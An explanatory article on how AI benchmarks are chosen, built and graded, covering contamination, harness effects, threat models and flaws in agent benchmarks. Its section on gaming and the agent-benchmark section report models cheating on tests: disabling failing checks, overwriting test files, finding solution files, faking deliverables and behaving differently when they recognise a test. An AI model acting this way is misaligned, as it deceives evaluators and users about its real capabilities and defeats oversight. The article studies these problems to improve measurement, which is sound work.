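# How AI evaluation benchmarks are chosen, built and protected against gaming

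## What a benchmark score says and how it can mislead

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that people use to measure and compare AI systems. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks for language models (programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it), consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. The model picks an answer to each, a short program compares the answers with a key, and the share of correct answers is the score.

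Each question or task in a benchmark is an *item*. The *grader* decides whether an answer is correct. For MMLU, the grader is an answer key, but for an open question it may be a human expert or a second language model with a marking scheme. The *harness* is the software around the model during the test. On a multiple-choice quiz, it does little more than put each question in a prompt and extract the chosen letter from the reply. It does much more on a task such as repairing a faulty program. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), the harness builds the prompt from the task description and a catalogue of tools, runs the commands the model writes, handles errors, compresses the record of the work as it grows, and stops after some number of steps. Many papers call the harness a scaffold.

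People used benchmarks to choose computers before they used them to choose AI methods. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to 1962, when published reports began to compare machines on standard tasks so that customers did not have to weigh up every feature by hand. Buyers still use scores, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of test results. Researchers treat a higher score as evidence that a new method works, and companies advertise with it. Google, for example, launched its Gemini models with results on more than 50 benchmarks (Orr and Kang, *AI as a Sport*, 2024). Safety decisions now rely on scores too. The EU's AI Act calls for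 risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks" (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, *Measuring what matters*, 2025).

A benchmark score records only how often one model, in one harness, satisfied one grader on one list of items. A buyer who wants to know how a whole product will perform on her own work has to infer that from the score, as does a safety evaluator who wants to know the worst a model could do.

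### Capabilities, traits and constructs

A *capability* is what a model can do when it "tries", with suitable prompting and tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", so a failure under bad conditions doesn't prove that the capability is missing. A *trait*, which many sources call a "propensity", is how a model tends to behave when it could act otherwise. For example, being able to add up an invoice is a capability, while tending to admit that one line is illegible, when it would be just as easy to make up a figure, is a trait.

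A system's traits can determine whether it succeeds at a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes tests for four traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one doesn't know. Systems with similar capabilities but different traits performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways. More ability only helps on a capability item, but a model can have too much or too little of a trait, so each item in the follow-up work, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), is scored against a lower and an upper bound. An investment task, for example, might require some caution, but not so much that the model never invests.

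The *construct* is the capability or trait that a benchmark's builders want to measure. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the score reflects that construct and nothing else. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a CAISI post by Keller, Steed and Bergman, gives an example from mathematics. People claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning, but the benchmark measured how accurately it answers mathematics problems. A model could answer them well by recognising familiar types of problem.

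A benchmark can test much less than its creators set out to cover. One of the creators of ImageNet, the image collection behind the most influential benchmark of the 2010s, described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. The version used in competition has 1,000 categories, which include 118 dog breeds but only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, 2021). A high score is evidence of how well a model recognizes those categories, but not of how well it recognizes objects in general. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sensibly concludes that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. A score supports a claim only together with further assumptions, and whoever makes the claim has to state them and find evidence for them.

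### What goes into the number

Two teams can test the same model on the same items and publish very different scores because they used different harnesses. The effect is largest for agents, models that use tools and work through a task over many steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* collects cases from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software faults. Changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On a smaller version of the benchmark, the largest swing for a single model was nearly 48 points. These differences can exceed the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers routinely present as meaningful advances in models.

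*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment that ran three models on 15 retail customer-service tasks, changing only which of the benchmark's four built-in harnesses was used. GPT-4o solved 10 tasks in one harness and 6 in another. With only 15 tasks and one attempt at each, some of that difference will be noise, though all three models scored lowest in the same harness. Scores can also vary when the harness is fixed. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) cites more than 200,000 runs in which the allocation of computing containers and random seeds materially shifted the pass rate.

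How much the choice of harness matters depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports a measure of how similarly different harnesses rank the same models. It was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the uncertainty around the lower figure is wide (roughly 0 to 0.58). It therefore makes sense to test across several harnesses when the question is about the model itself. A buyer who will use one particular model in one particular harness can just test that combination.

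*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into getting a model to perform at its best. They might reword an instruction that the model keeps misreading, or allow it more reasoning before it answers. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and the second model's score is then a poor measure of what it can do. Testers can also make the opposite error, tuning their prompts so closely to the test items that the result overstates the model's capability. *Best Practice* (2026) warns about this in its guidance on elicitation, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

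A score also depends on which items the benchmark happens to include. A benchmark of 100 algebra questions is a small sample of all the algebra questions that someone might have written. In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore distinguishes accuracy on the fixed benchmark from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the first is a fair estimate of the second. The items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they must be drawn independently from the same population; and there must be enough of them. On a test of 100 items, a model that solves 60% of similar questions in general has a standard error of about 5 points, so it will usually score between 50% and 70%. Two models five points apart on such a test may well be equally good.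 Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used any statistical test in their comparisons.

*Contamination* breaks the condition of independence because the model gets information about the answers by some means other than the ability being tested. Suppose a model solves 60% of new items, but its training data included 30 of a benchmark's 100 items, with their answers. If it answers those 30 correctly from memory and solves 60% of the other 70, which is 42, it scores 72%.

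Such a model would score 72% or higher by luck alone only about once in a hundred tests, but an outsider who sees the score and doesn't know the true rate has no reason to suspect a leak. A better model that solves 70% of new items and has seen none of these would score about 70% and rank below it. More generally, if a model has memorised a share *c* of the items and solves a share *p* of new ones, its expected score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*, so the leak adds *c*(1 − *p*). The same leak therefore adds more to the scores of weaker models. A 30% leak adds 12 points for the model that scored 72%, 24 for one that solves only 20% of new items, and 3 for one that solves 90%. The formula simplifies by assuming perfect recall, but the main difficulty in practice is that *c* is unknown.

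### Goodhart's law and four ways of gaming

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops measuring well. Publications, funding and sales depend on benchmark scores, so developers have reason to raise scores in the easiest way, which often isn't teaching the model the skill being tested. Four shortcuts are common.

The developer can train the model on the test, even unintentionally. Companies collect training text from the web in bulk, and test items or similar material get collected with it. Orr and Kang mention a widely used training dataset that turned out to contain items from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding.

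A developer can also try fifty versions of a model on the same items and keep the highest scorer, which partly selects for luck with those items. The result is *overfitting*, an improvement on the benchmark's own items that does not carry over to new items of the same kind. Duda and Hart warned of it in their 1973 textbook as "training on the testing data". The usual defence is a *private test set*, whose items model developers are not allowed to see. NIST's testing programme AITE, which PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026), uses such sequestered data.

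A model can cheat during the test itself. The International Network's examples include looking up the benchmark's answers online and finding solution files left in the test environment. A model that has to make a program pass its checks can also switch off the check that fails. This last trick is *grader gaming*, which means satisfying the grader without doing the task the testers intended.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, for instance because a supposed customer email reads like an exam question. This recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, does most harm to tests of traits, since good behaviour under observation is weak evidence about behaviour in use. Testers can't rule it out by reading transcripts. As the International Network cautions, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output, and how to measure that is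 an open research question.

### From shared speech tests to language models

Researchers shared test data before the 1980s. In the early 1960s, Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Labs had 50 people write the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and offered copies to other laboratories for the cost of reproduction and postage. The shared data proved useful almost immediately. Orr and Kang recount that one published recognition method had a reported accuracy of 78.4% but was only 19.6% accurate on the common set.

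The modern benchmark came out of funders' loss of trust in AI research by the mid-1980s. The US defence research agency DARPA had put millions of dollars into AI projects that promised far more than they delivered. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, started a speech-recognition programme in which everyone would work on the same precisely defined task with the same data, and NIST, as a neutral party, would run the evaluation. The programme produced TIMIT, a set of 6,300 recorded sentences from 630 speakers, divided into training and test sets. Some researchers hated the arrangement and compared it to being back in first grade. But funders could now see progress without relying on an engineer's word, and researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour.

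Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a less favorable account of these tests. It says DARPA's 1987 speech benchmark showed that state-of-the-art AI could not beat "dumb" statistical methods, and that this result helped bring on a funding winter. The two accounts are compatible if the tests discredited one approach and won funding for the other. Freiesleben and Zezulka do credit DARPA's framework with helping the field move from hand-built symbolic systems to machine learning.

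Benchmarks also reached *saturation*, the point at which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Researchers tested methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1998, for years, until the methods reached about 99.87% accuracy. ImageNet was much harder. Its annual competition ran from 2010 to 2017, and in 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat the other entries by so much that it turned the field towards deep learning. Language benchmarks followed, first GLUE and then broad collections such as MMLU, whose results company heads now report to shareholders.

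The critics of benchmarks were largely right, but people kept using benchmarks anyway. Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", accepts nearly all of the case against them in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Statisticians wanted test sets locked away, but practitioners put them on the internet. Benchmarks persist partly because a shared test is cheap and gives an answer within hours. Barocas and colleagues also argue that if each laboratory collected its own data, the sets would differ too much for any comparison, even if the laboratories carefully tried to follow the same recipe. Rankings have also proved more reliable than scores. When researchers tested the same image models on new data, the rankings held up well, though the scores did not.

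*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) relays an argument from Koch and Peterson that when prestige depends on setting accuracy records, researchers stick to refining proven methods, and approaches that don't improve with scale alone fall out of use. A winning score can also be of little use to whoever asked for it. In 2009, Netflix paid a million dollars for a 10% improvement in predicting film ratings, but it never deployed the winning system, a blend of 104 algorithms.

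Hardt doubts that benchmark rankings will remain as reliable as they were in the ImageNet years. Developers at that time trained their models on the same known data, so a higher rank meant a better method. Language models train on much of the web, and a high rank may only mean that a model was trained more on data relevant to the test. Broad benchmarks also average over many unrelated tasks, so adding a few weak models to the comparison can change which of the strong ones ranks first.

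## Choosing which capabilities and traits to test

Evaluators decide what to measure from five main starting points: a theory of what intelligence consists of, a harm they fear, work people already pay for, failures someone has seen, or a list in a law or policy. The starting point has a large effect on the results. In the autumn of 2025, for example, AI models looked close to human level on one benchmark of paid work and nearly useless on another.

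### Theories of ability

For over a century, psychologists have given people large sets of tests and looked at which scores correlate. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory organises the results as a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. An evaluator can take the abilities from this theory, adapt the human tests for them to a machine, and report a score for each ability.

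*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper lists ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and divides most of them further. General knowledge, for example, is split into common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2% each. The paper describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed dataset. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time.

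| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

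Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. A theory of ability helps test designers find gaps like this, which an ordinary exam would miss because its writers assume that candidates can form lasting memories.

The total is less useful. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage and still be badly impaired, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues for making weak abilities count more heavily. It averages the ten scores, *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, using the formula ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/*p*), where the exponent *p* can vary. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With *p* = ½ it gets about 49%. As *p* approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and a single zero brings the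 overall score to zero.

It's also unclear how much of a theory about people applies to machines. Psychologists developed the theory independently of AI, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that AI researchers chose how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and what counts as a pass, and argues that they should disclose those choices. One contentious choice is the inclusion of working memory and processing speed, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) consider uninformative about AI systems in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. These two abilities make up a fifth of the total above, and GPT-5 would score 62.5% without them.

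Zhou and colleagues rate the test items as well as the models. They wrote 18 scales for what an item demands. Eleven cover cognitive skills such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings correlated with the levels the people agreed on at an average of 0.86.

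The researchers then ran 15 models on the items. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items that are not more demanding on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It answered 62% of the relevant items correctly. Adding more of the hardest items could push that figure below 40%, but the estimated ability would stay at 4.3.

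These ratings also predict success on new items. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to estimate from an item's ratings whether the model would get it right. They scored the program by how often it ranked a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.84 on items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the question's text did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which summarizes the version later published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That may be a different statistic. In the preprint, GPT-4o's ranking score is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks.

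Someone choosing what to test can use the ratings to find abilities that existing benchmarks rarely test. Very few items require much verbal expression, spatial reasoning or understanding of other people's beliefs and intentions. But a hospital or a regulator can't tell from the ratings whether any of these is worth paying to measure. The ratings also cover only text, include few items at the highest level, and leave out traits, which the authors encourage others to add.

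### Threat models

To build a threat model, an evaluator starts with a harm and works back to the skills someone would need to cause it. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the British government's AI Security Institute, calls this a "risk model" and describes it as a theory of how the characteristic being measured could lead to real-world harm. The evaluator describes the attacker and the victim, lists the steps the attacker would take to harm the victim, and tests the model on the steps where its help would make the most difference.

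Suppose the feared harm is the theft of a hospital's patient records. The attacker has to learn what software the hospital runs, find an unfixed flaw in it, write a program that exploits the flaw, then get in and copy the records unnoticed. Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw takes rare expertise, so a capable model could help most with these two steps. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, examines them for open-source software and compares three existing tests.

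In HonestCyberEval, the testers plant vulnerable lines in a program and show the model the relevant section of code. BountyBench is closer to how security professionals work and covers more stages of an attack. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of vulnerabilities, and the model has to find and exploit them from start to finish.

With a threat model, evaluators can tell what a score means in practice. If a model can't exploit a flaw even when testers show it the code, it probably won't help an attacker who has to search for one. But evaluators can only test the attacks they have thought of. All three tests leave out code-breaking, for example, and a model that is poor at exploiting flaws might still write an email that tricks a nurse into giving away a password. According to UK AISI, the International Network's members and industry participants did not settle whether evaluations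 should use risk models, partly because some evaluations, such as runs of public benchmarks, aren't meant to measure risk. A claim that a model is safe to release seems to need a risk model, since it is a claim about harm.

### Real work

Another approach is to collect jobs that people have been paid to do and see whether an AI can do them. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelancing website. They removed the categories that didn't suit a standard test, advertised for freelancers in the remaining 43, and bought samples of past work for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of checks and some additions from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project contains the client's brief, the input files and the finished human work. The median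 project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Three people compare each AI submission with the human one and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of submissions that pass. In October 2025, the best of six agents, Manus, reached 2.5%, or about six projects. These were mostly cheap projects, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total. The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easier when nearly every submission fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as the submissions become more complex.

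The scores then rose quickly. Less than eight months after the launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that about a year after the launch, the top models were producing passable work around a fifth of the time. On 240 projects, a score of 20% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so luck can't explain the rise. The Center ran the newer models with stronger harnesses, which may explain part of it.

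Businesses and economists can understand the results of a benchmark of real work without a theory of intelligence, but those results depend heavily on which work it includes. GDPval, which OpenAI released about a month before the Remote Labor Index, also consists of economically valuable tasks, and models came close to human parity on it. Mazeika and colleagues explain that GDPval tests kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing and web search, whereas their Remote Labor Index tests whole commissioned projects.

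Even whole commissions are more clearly defined than most jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they conclude that high scores wouldn't show that AI can automate a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index, for example, excludes tutoring and project management because they involve dealing with clients or colleagues. Choosing tasks that people pay for is also a poor way to find dangerous capabilities, since few clients openly pay for them.

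### Failures seen in use or testing

Evaluators can also collect failures, group them, and ask what missing capability or unwanted trait would explain each group. They then write new items that could trigger the same failure and check whether it recurs.

Mazeika and colleagues had their judges explain every verdict in writing, so they could sort about 400 of these evaluations by type of failure. The work was of poor quality in 45.6% of cases, incomplete in 35.7%, and included corrupted files in 17.6% (one submission could have several faults). Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes, or drew a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. The researchers attribute many of these failures to the agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when that means looking at images or trying out a game. An evaluator could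 test for this by giving models flawed drawings and asking them to find the mistakes.

The same projects also revealed a trait to test, the tendency to cheat. IT Brew reports that the team first noticed agents cheating while running the Remote Labor Index, for instance by using an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. The Center for AI Safety then built CheatBench to measure how often models take such shortcuts.

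A failure that has already happened is clearly possible, but people notice some failures much more easily than others. They will usually spot a corrupted file, but if a model conceals a shortcut well, they may never have a reason to write a test for it. News coverage also affects what researchers study. Mantas Mazeika told IT Brew that recent incidents with AI agents had pushed him towards practical measurements, perhaps at the expense of longer-term scientific understanding. He also called the lack of good tests for models' goals and values a "glaring omission".

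### Law and policy

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks their models may pose. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to comply. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that providers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. An appendix lists model capabilities and propensities, or traits, that can contribute to such risks. The capabilities include offensive cyber skills, manipulation and deception, long-term planning, evading human oversight and automating AI research. The propensities include hallucination, discriminatory bias, collusion with other AI systems and resistance to having one's goals changed.

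The phrase "offensive cyber capabilities" is too broad to write a test item from, since it could cover anything from drafting a fraudulent email to disabling a power station. The Code therefore requires evaluations to target specific risks, which providers describe through scenarios, and it sets quality rules for the tests. In practice, providers use the legal list to decide which threat models to build. A provider starting from the list's cyber entry might choose the scenario in which a criminal searches open-source code for unknown flaws, and would then arrive at tests like those compared by Mougan and colleagues.

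Policy can guide the choice of what to test even when no law requires it. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a speaker from the research organisation RAND recommends testing capabilities that relate to policymakers' existing concerns and to tools they already have, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention. These capabilities may not be the most worrying in isolation, but someone can act on the results. But a new danger may not fit any existing law or treaty, and a list that many parties had to negotiate will change more slowly than the models do.

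### Ranking the candidates when money is short

These five approaches will produce far more candidates than anyone can test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers evaluators with limited resources to the article by Mougan and colleagues, which grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office. Mougan and colleagues adapt the principle of proportionality in EU law, which requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced.

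A test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should reflect real conditions, relate closely to the risk, follow sound measurement practice, and detect meaningful differences in performance. A saturated benchmark can't detect these differences, however realistic it is.

A test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes money, computing time, staff time and intrusion, such as demanding access to sensitive parts of a model. If two tests are equally informative and one costs half as much, the evaluator should drop the more expensive one. Among the remaining tests, a more informative test is always more burdensome. Balancing means choosing one that fits the likely severity of the harm and the resources of the company that has to run it.

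Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests. An evaluator worried about cyberattacks could run HonestCyberEval first and stop if the model clearly fails. Success would be only a weak sign of danger, because the testers gave the model so much help, but it would justify paying for BountyBench and perhaps then CyberGym. This saves money only if models that fail early really lack the ability, so evaluators need to make some effort to elicit it even in the cheap test.

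The scheme works better for choosing among tests of one risk than for dividing a budget between risks. The paper acknowledges that there is no agreed way to measure how informative a test is, and that the final balance takes judgement. Choosing between a cyber test and a biological one requires at least rough estimates of how likely and how severe each harm is. It also helps to ask which result would change a decision, because if a company will restrict access to a model whatever its score, the money is better spent elsewhere.

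### Do evaluators choose what is easy to score?

Critics object, with good evidence, that evaluators test whatever a computer can mark and justify the choice afterwards. The International Network warns that automated grading pushes evaluators towards things a machine can easily score, even if they are only proxies for what the evaluators care about. The gaps that Zhou and colleagues found fit this pattern, since verbal expression and social understanding are hard to mark with an answer key. The Remote Labor Index, which was meant to represent the market for remote work, kept only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It dropped search-engine optimisation because the results take time to appear, and back-end programming because judges couldn't easily assess it in a web browser.

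Hard-to-score work can be tested if someone pays for human judges. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed marking schemes and found that a design could satisfy every line and still fall below professional standards, so they had people judge each project as a whole. Each judgement took 11.4 minutes on average and each project got three, so grading one agent on all 240 projects takes about 137 hours. Paying for that time costs more than using an answer key, but a company that trains large models can easily afford it. An easily scored proxy can also be good enough for a particular purpose, as HonestCyberEval is for screening out weak models.

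This reply answers only part of the objection. Human judges can assess a finished logo, but they can't assess tutoring or teamwork from a folder of files. Nobody has to justify leaving out a test that was never built, either. The International Network recommends that evaluators decide explicitly whether to automate grading, and that they check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Evaluators should also publish what they excluded and why, as Mazeika and colleagues did.

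### Who makes the choice

Academics make many of the choices about what to test early on, because other evaluators reuse their benchmarks. The International Network expects most third-party evaluators to start by surveying public benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues took their 20 benchmarks mainly from papers at six AI conferences in 2024, so the gaps they found reflect what researchers at those conferences chose to build.

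AI companies also choose what to test, both when they publish their own benchmarks, as OpenAI did with GDPval, and when they select tests to meet the EU's requirements. Governments decide which risks companies must examine, and their institutes advise on methods. The institutes have not settled what should come first, and UK AISI lists prioritisation among the open questions from the Network's 2025 meeting in San Diego.

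Funders have influence through the people they support. A Microsoft grant programme supported the work of Zhou and colleagues, some of whom worked at Microsoft Research. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-authored both the *Science* article and HonestCyberEval, one of the three tests the article compares.

The group choosing what to test can be small. One nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, led the work on *A Definition of AGI*, developed the Remote Labor Index with the company Scale AI, and built CheatBench. Three projects from one organisation are weaker evidence of a consensus about what matters than three from independent groups, though that doesn't make any of them a bad test.

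## Turning a capability into tasks and a score

Suppose an accountancy firm wants to know whether a model can check invoices. To build a benchmark, the firm has to define the skill, split it into parts, collect invoices, choose a grader, measure how well people do on the same tasks, and decide which claims the score will support. The definition comes first because careful grading doesn't help if the benchmark tests the wrong skill.

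### Defining the skill and its parts

The firm's definition might read: "Given a supplier's invoice and the purchase order behind it, list every difference in price, quantity or tax." Anyone can use that to tell whether a task belongs in the benchmark. The firm should also state what it leaves out, which might include handwritten invoices, invoices in other languages, and fraud detection, which is a different skill from finding mismatches. Some constructs, such as reasoning, have no agreed definition. Bean and colleagues suggest that people who test such constructs also state what doesn't count, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning.

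Checking an invoice takes at least four skills: reading the figures, matching lines between two documents, doing arithmetic, and knowing the tax rules. If a model fails on 30% of invoices, the firm can't tell from that score alone which skill is missing, so it could add items that test one skill at a time. For instance, it could type out some invoices as plain text, so that any failures on those can't be due to misreading the page.

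Items can also require skills that nobody meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a structured format such as JSON, which models sometimes get wrong. A model that gets every answer right but misplaces a bracket could score zero. Builders can test formatting separately or let the model try again. OpenAI built GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, to test reasoning, so it gave its own model a calculator to prevent arithmetic slips. But the calculator wasn't part of the benchmark, so a team that leaves it out may get a lower score for the same model. Bean and colleagues prefer to let models answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5, which the grader calculates.

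### Choosing the items

Taking 200 invoices from the top of the pile, which statisticians call convenience sampling, is the quickest method, but they might all come from December or from one big supplier. Drawing at random from all of last year's invoices avoids this problem, though it may yield too few rare cases. If 2% of invoices contain a tax error, a random 200 will include about four, far too few to measure how often the model catches them.

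With stratified sampling, the firm divides the invoices into groups and draws a set number from each. It might draw 50 with tax errors and 150 without, then weight the results by how common each group is in its real workload. If the model handles 50% of the first group correctly and 90% of the second, its raw score is 80%. If 2% of the firm's invoices have tax errors, the model's estimated accuracy on the real workload is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 90%, or about 89%.

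Builders who reuse an exam inherit the choices of whoever wrote it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that keeps the arithmetic simple because calculators are banned. A high score therefore wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. Exams also rarely ask the same question in several wordings, but a benchmark for language models should include some variants because the models are sensitive to small changes in wording.

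### Choosing the grader

Exact matching against an answer key takes little compute and is consistent, but it can reject "£1,200.00" because the key has "1200". A looser grader that only checks whether the reply contains the right text will accept "it isn't 1200", as well as a reply that lists every possible amount. Builders should tell the model which format to use and write items whose answers are hard to get right by guessing or listing.

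When answers vary too much to check against an answer key, builders can use a second language model as a judge. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a mistake by such a judge in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. The agent had to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer was 63 minutes, but the judge accepted the agent's answer of two figures that add up to 53.

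Even a fairly accurate judge distorts comparisons. Suppose it passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. A model that is right 90% of the time will score 86.5%, and one that is right 40% of the time will score 44%, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 42.5. For a model that is right two-thirds of the time, the two kinds of error cancel out and the score is correct. Comparing the judge's average with a human average can make a flawed judge look perfect, so builders need to compare the verdicts answer by answer.

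### When agents pass without succeeding

Agents' work is harder to grade because agents act in an environment, where they may change files or make bookings as well as produce text. Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a benchmark. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability the builders want to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded.

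The researchers collected 17 agent benchmarks, most of which leading AI companies had used when launching models between January 2024 and March 2025, and examined ten closely. Of those ten, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all had gaps in their reporting. The table shows some of the flaws as they stood in 2025, along with one from CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that some of the researchers had built.

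| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Doing nothing counts as refusing an impossible request | An idle agent gets 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can get 100% without doing the work |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the input's values but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looks for an attack command without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
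| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and the judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

In τ-bench, the agent plays a customer-service representative, and some customers ask for things it should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader passes the agent on these tasks if the booking database is unchanged, so an agent that never replies passes them too. That agent scored 38%, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

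Tests written by professional programmers can be incomplete too. One SWE-bench task was to make a charting program handle missing values in two columns of data, *x* and *y*. The existing test covered only rows where both values were missing, so a faulty fix passed even though it stops with an error when only one is missing.

A few simple checks would catch many of these flaws. Builders can run one agent that does nothing and another that outputs everything it can find, and investigate if either scores well above zero. They can write a program that carries out the correct solution, to prove that the task is possible. They can also check early results. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be broken, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. On the project's website, the UIUC Kang Lab also recommends scoring the agent's steps as well as the result and using frozen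 copies of websites, which would have prevented OSWorld's problem.

Zhu and colleagues turned their advice into a checklist and gave each benchmark one point for every requirement it met. These totals are a poor guide to quality, because one serious flaw can make a benchmark useless however many other requirements it meets. SWE-Lancer, for example, met eight of the ten requirements for task validity, even though an agent could get a perfect score by replacing the tests.

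### Setting a baseline

Whether 60% is a good score depends on what others would get. Guessing earns 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, so builders should first work out what a system without the skill would score. A human baseline then suggests what is achievable. On BIRD, where models turn plain-language questions into database queries, a human expert scored about 93% and an agent that did nothing scored zero.

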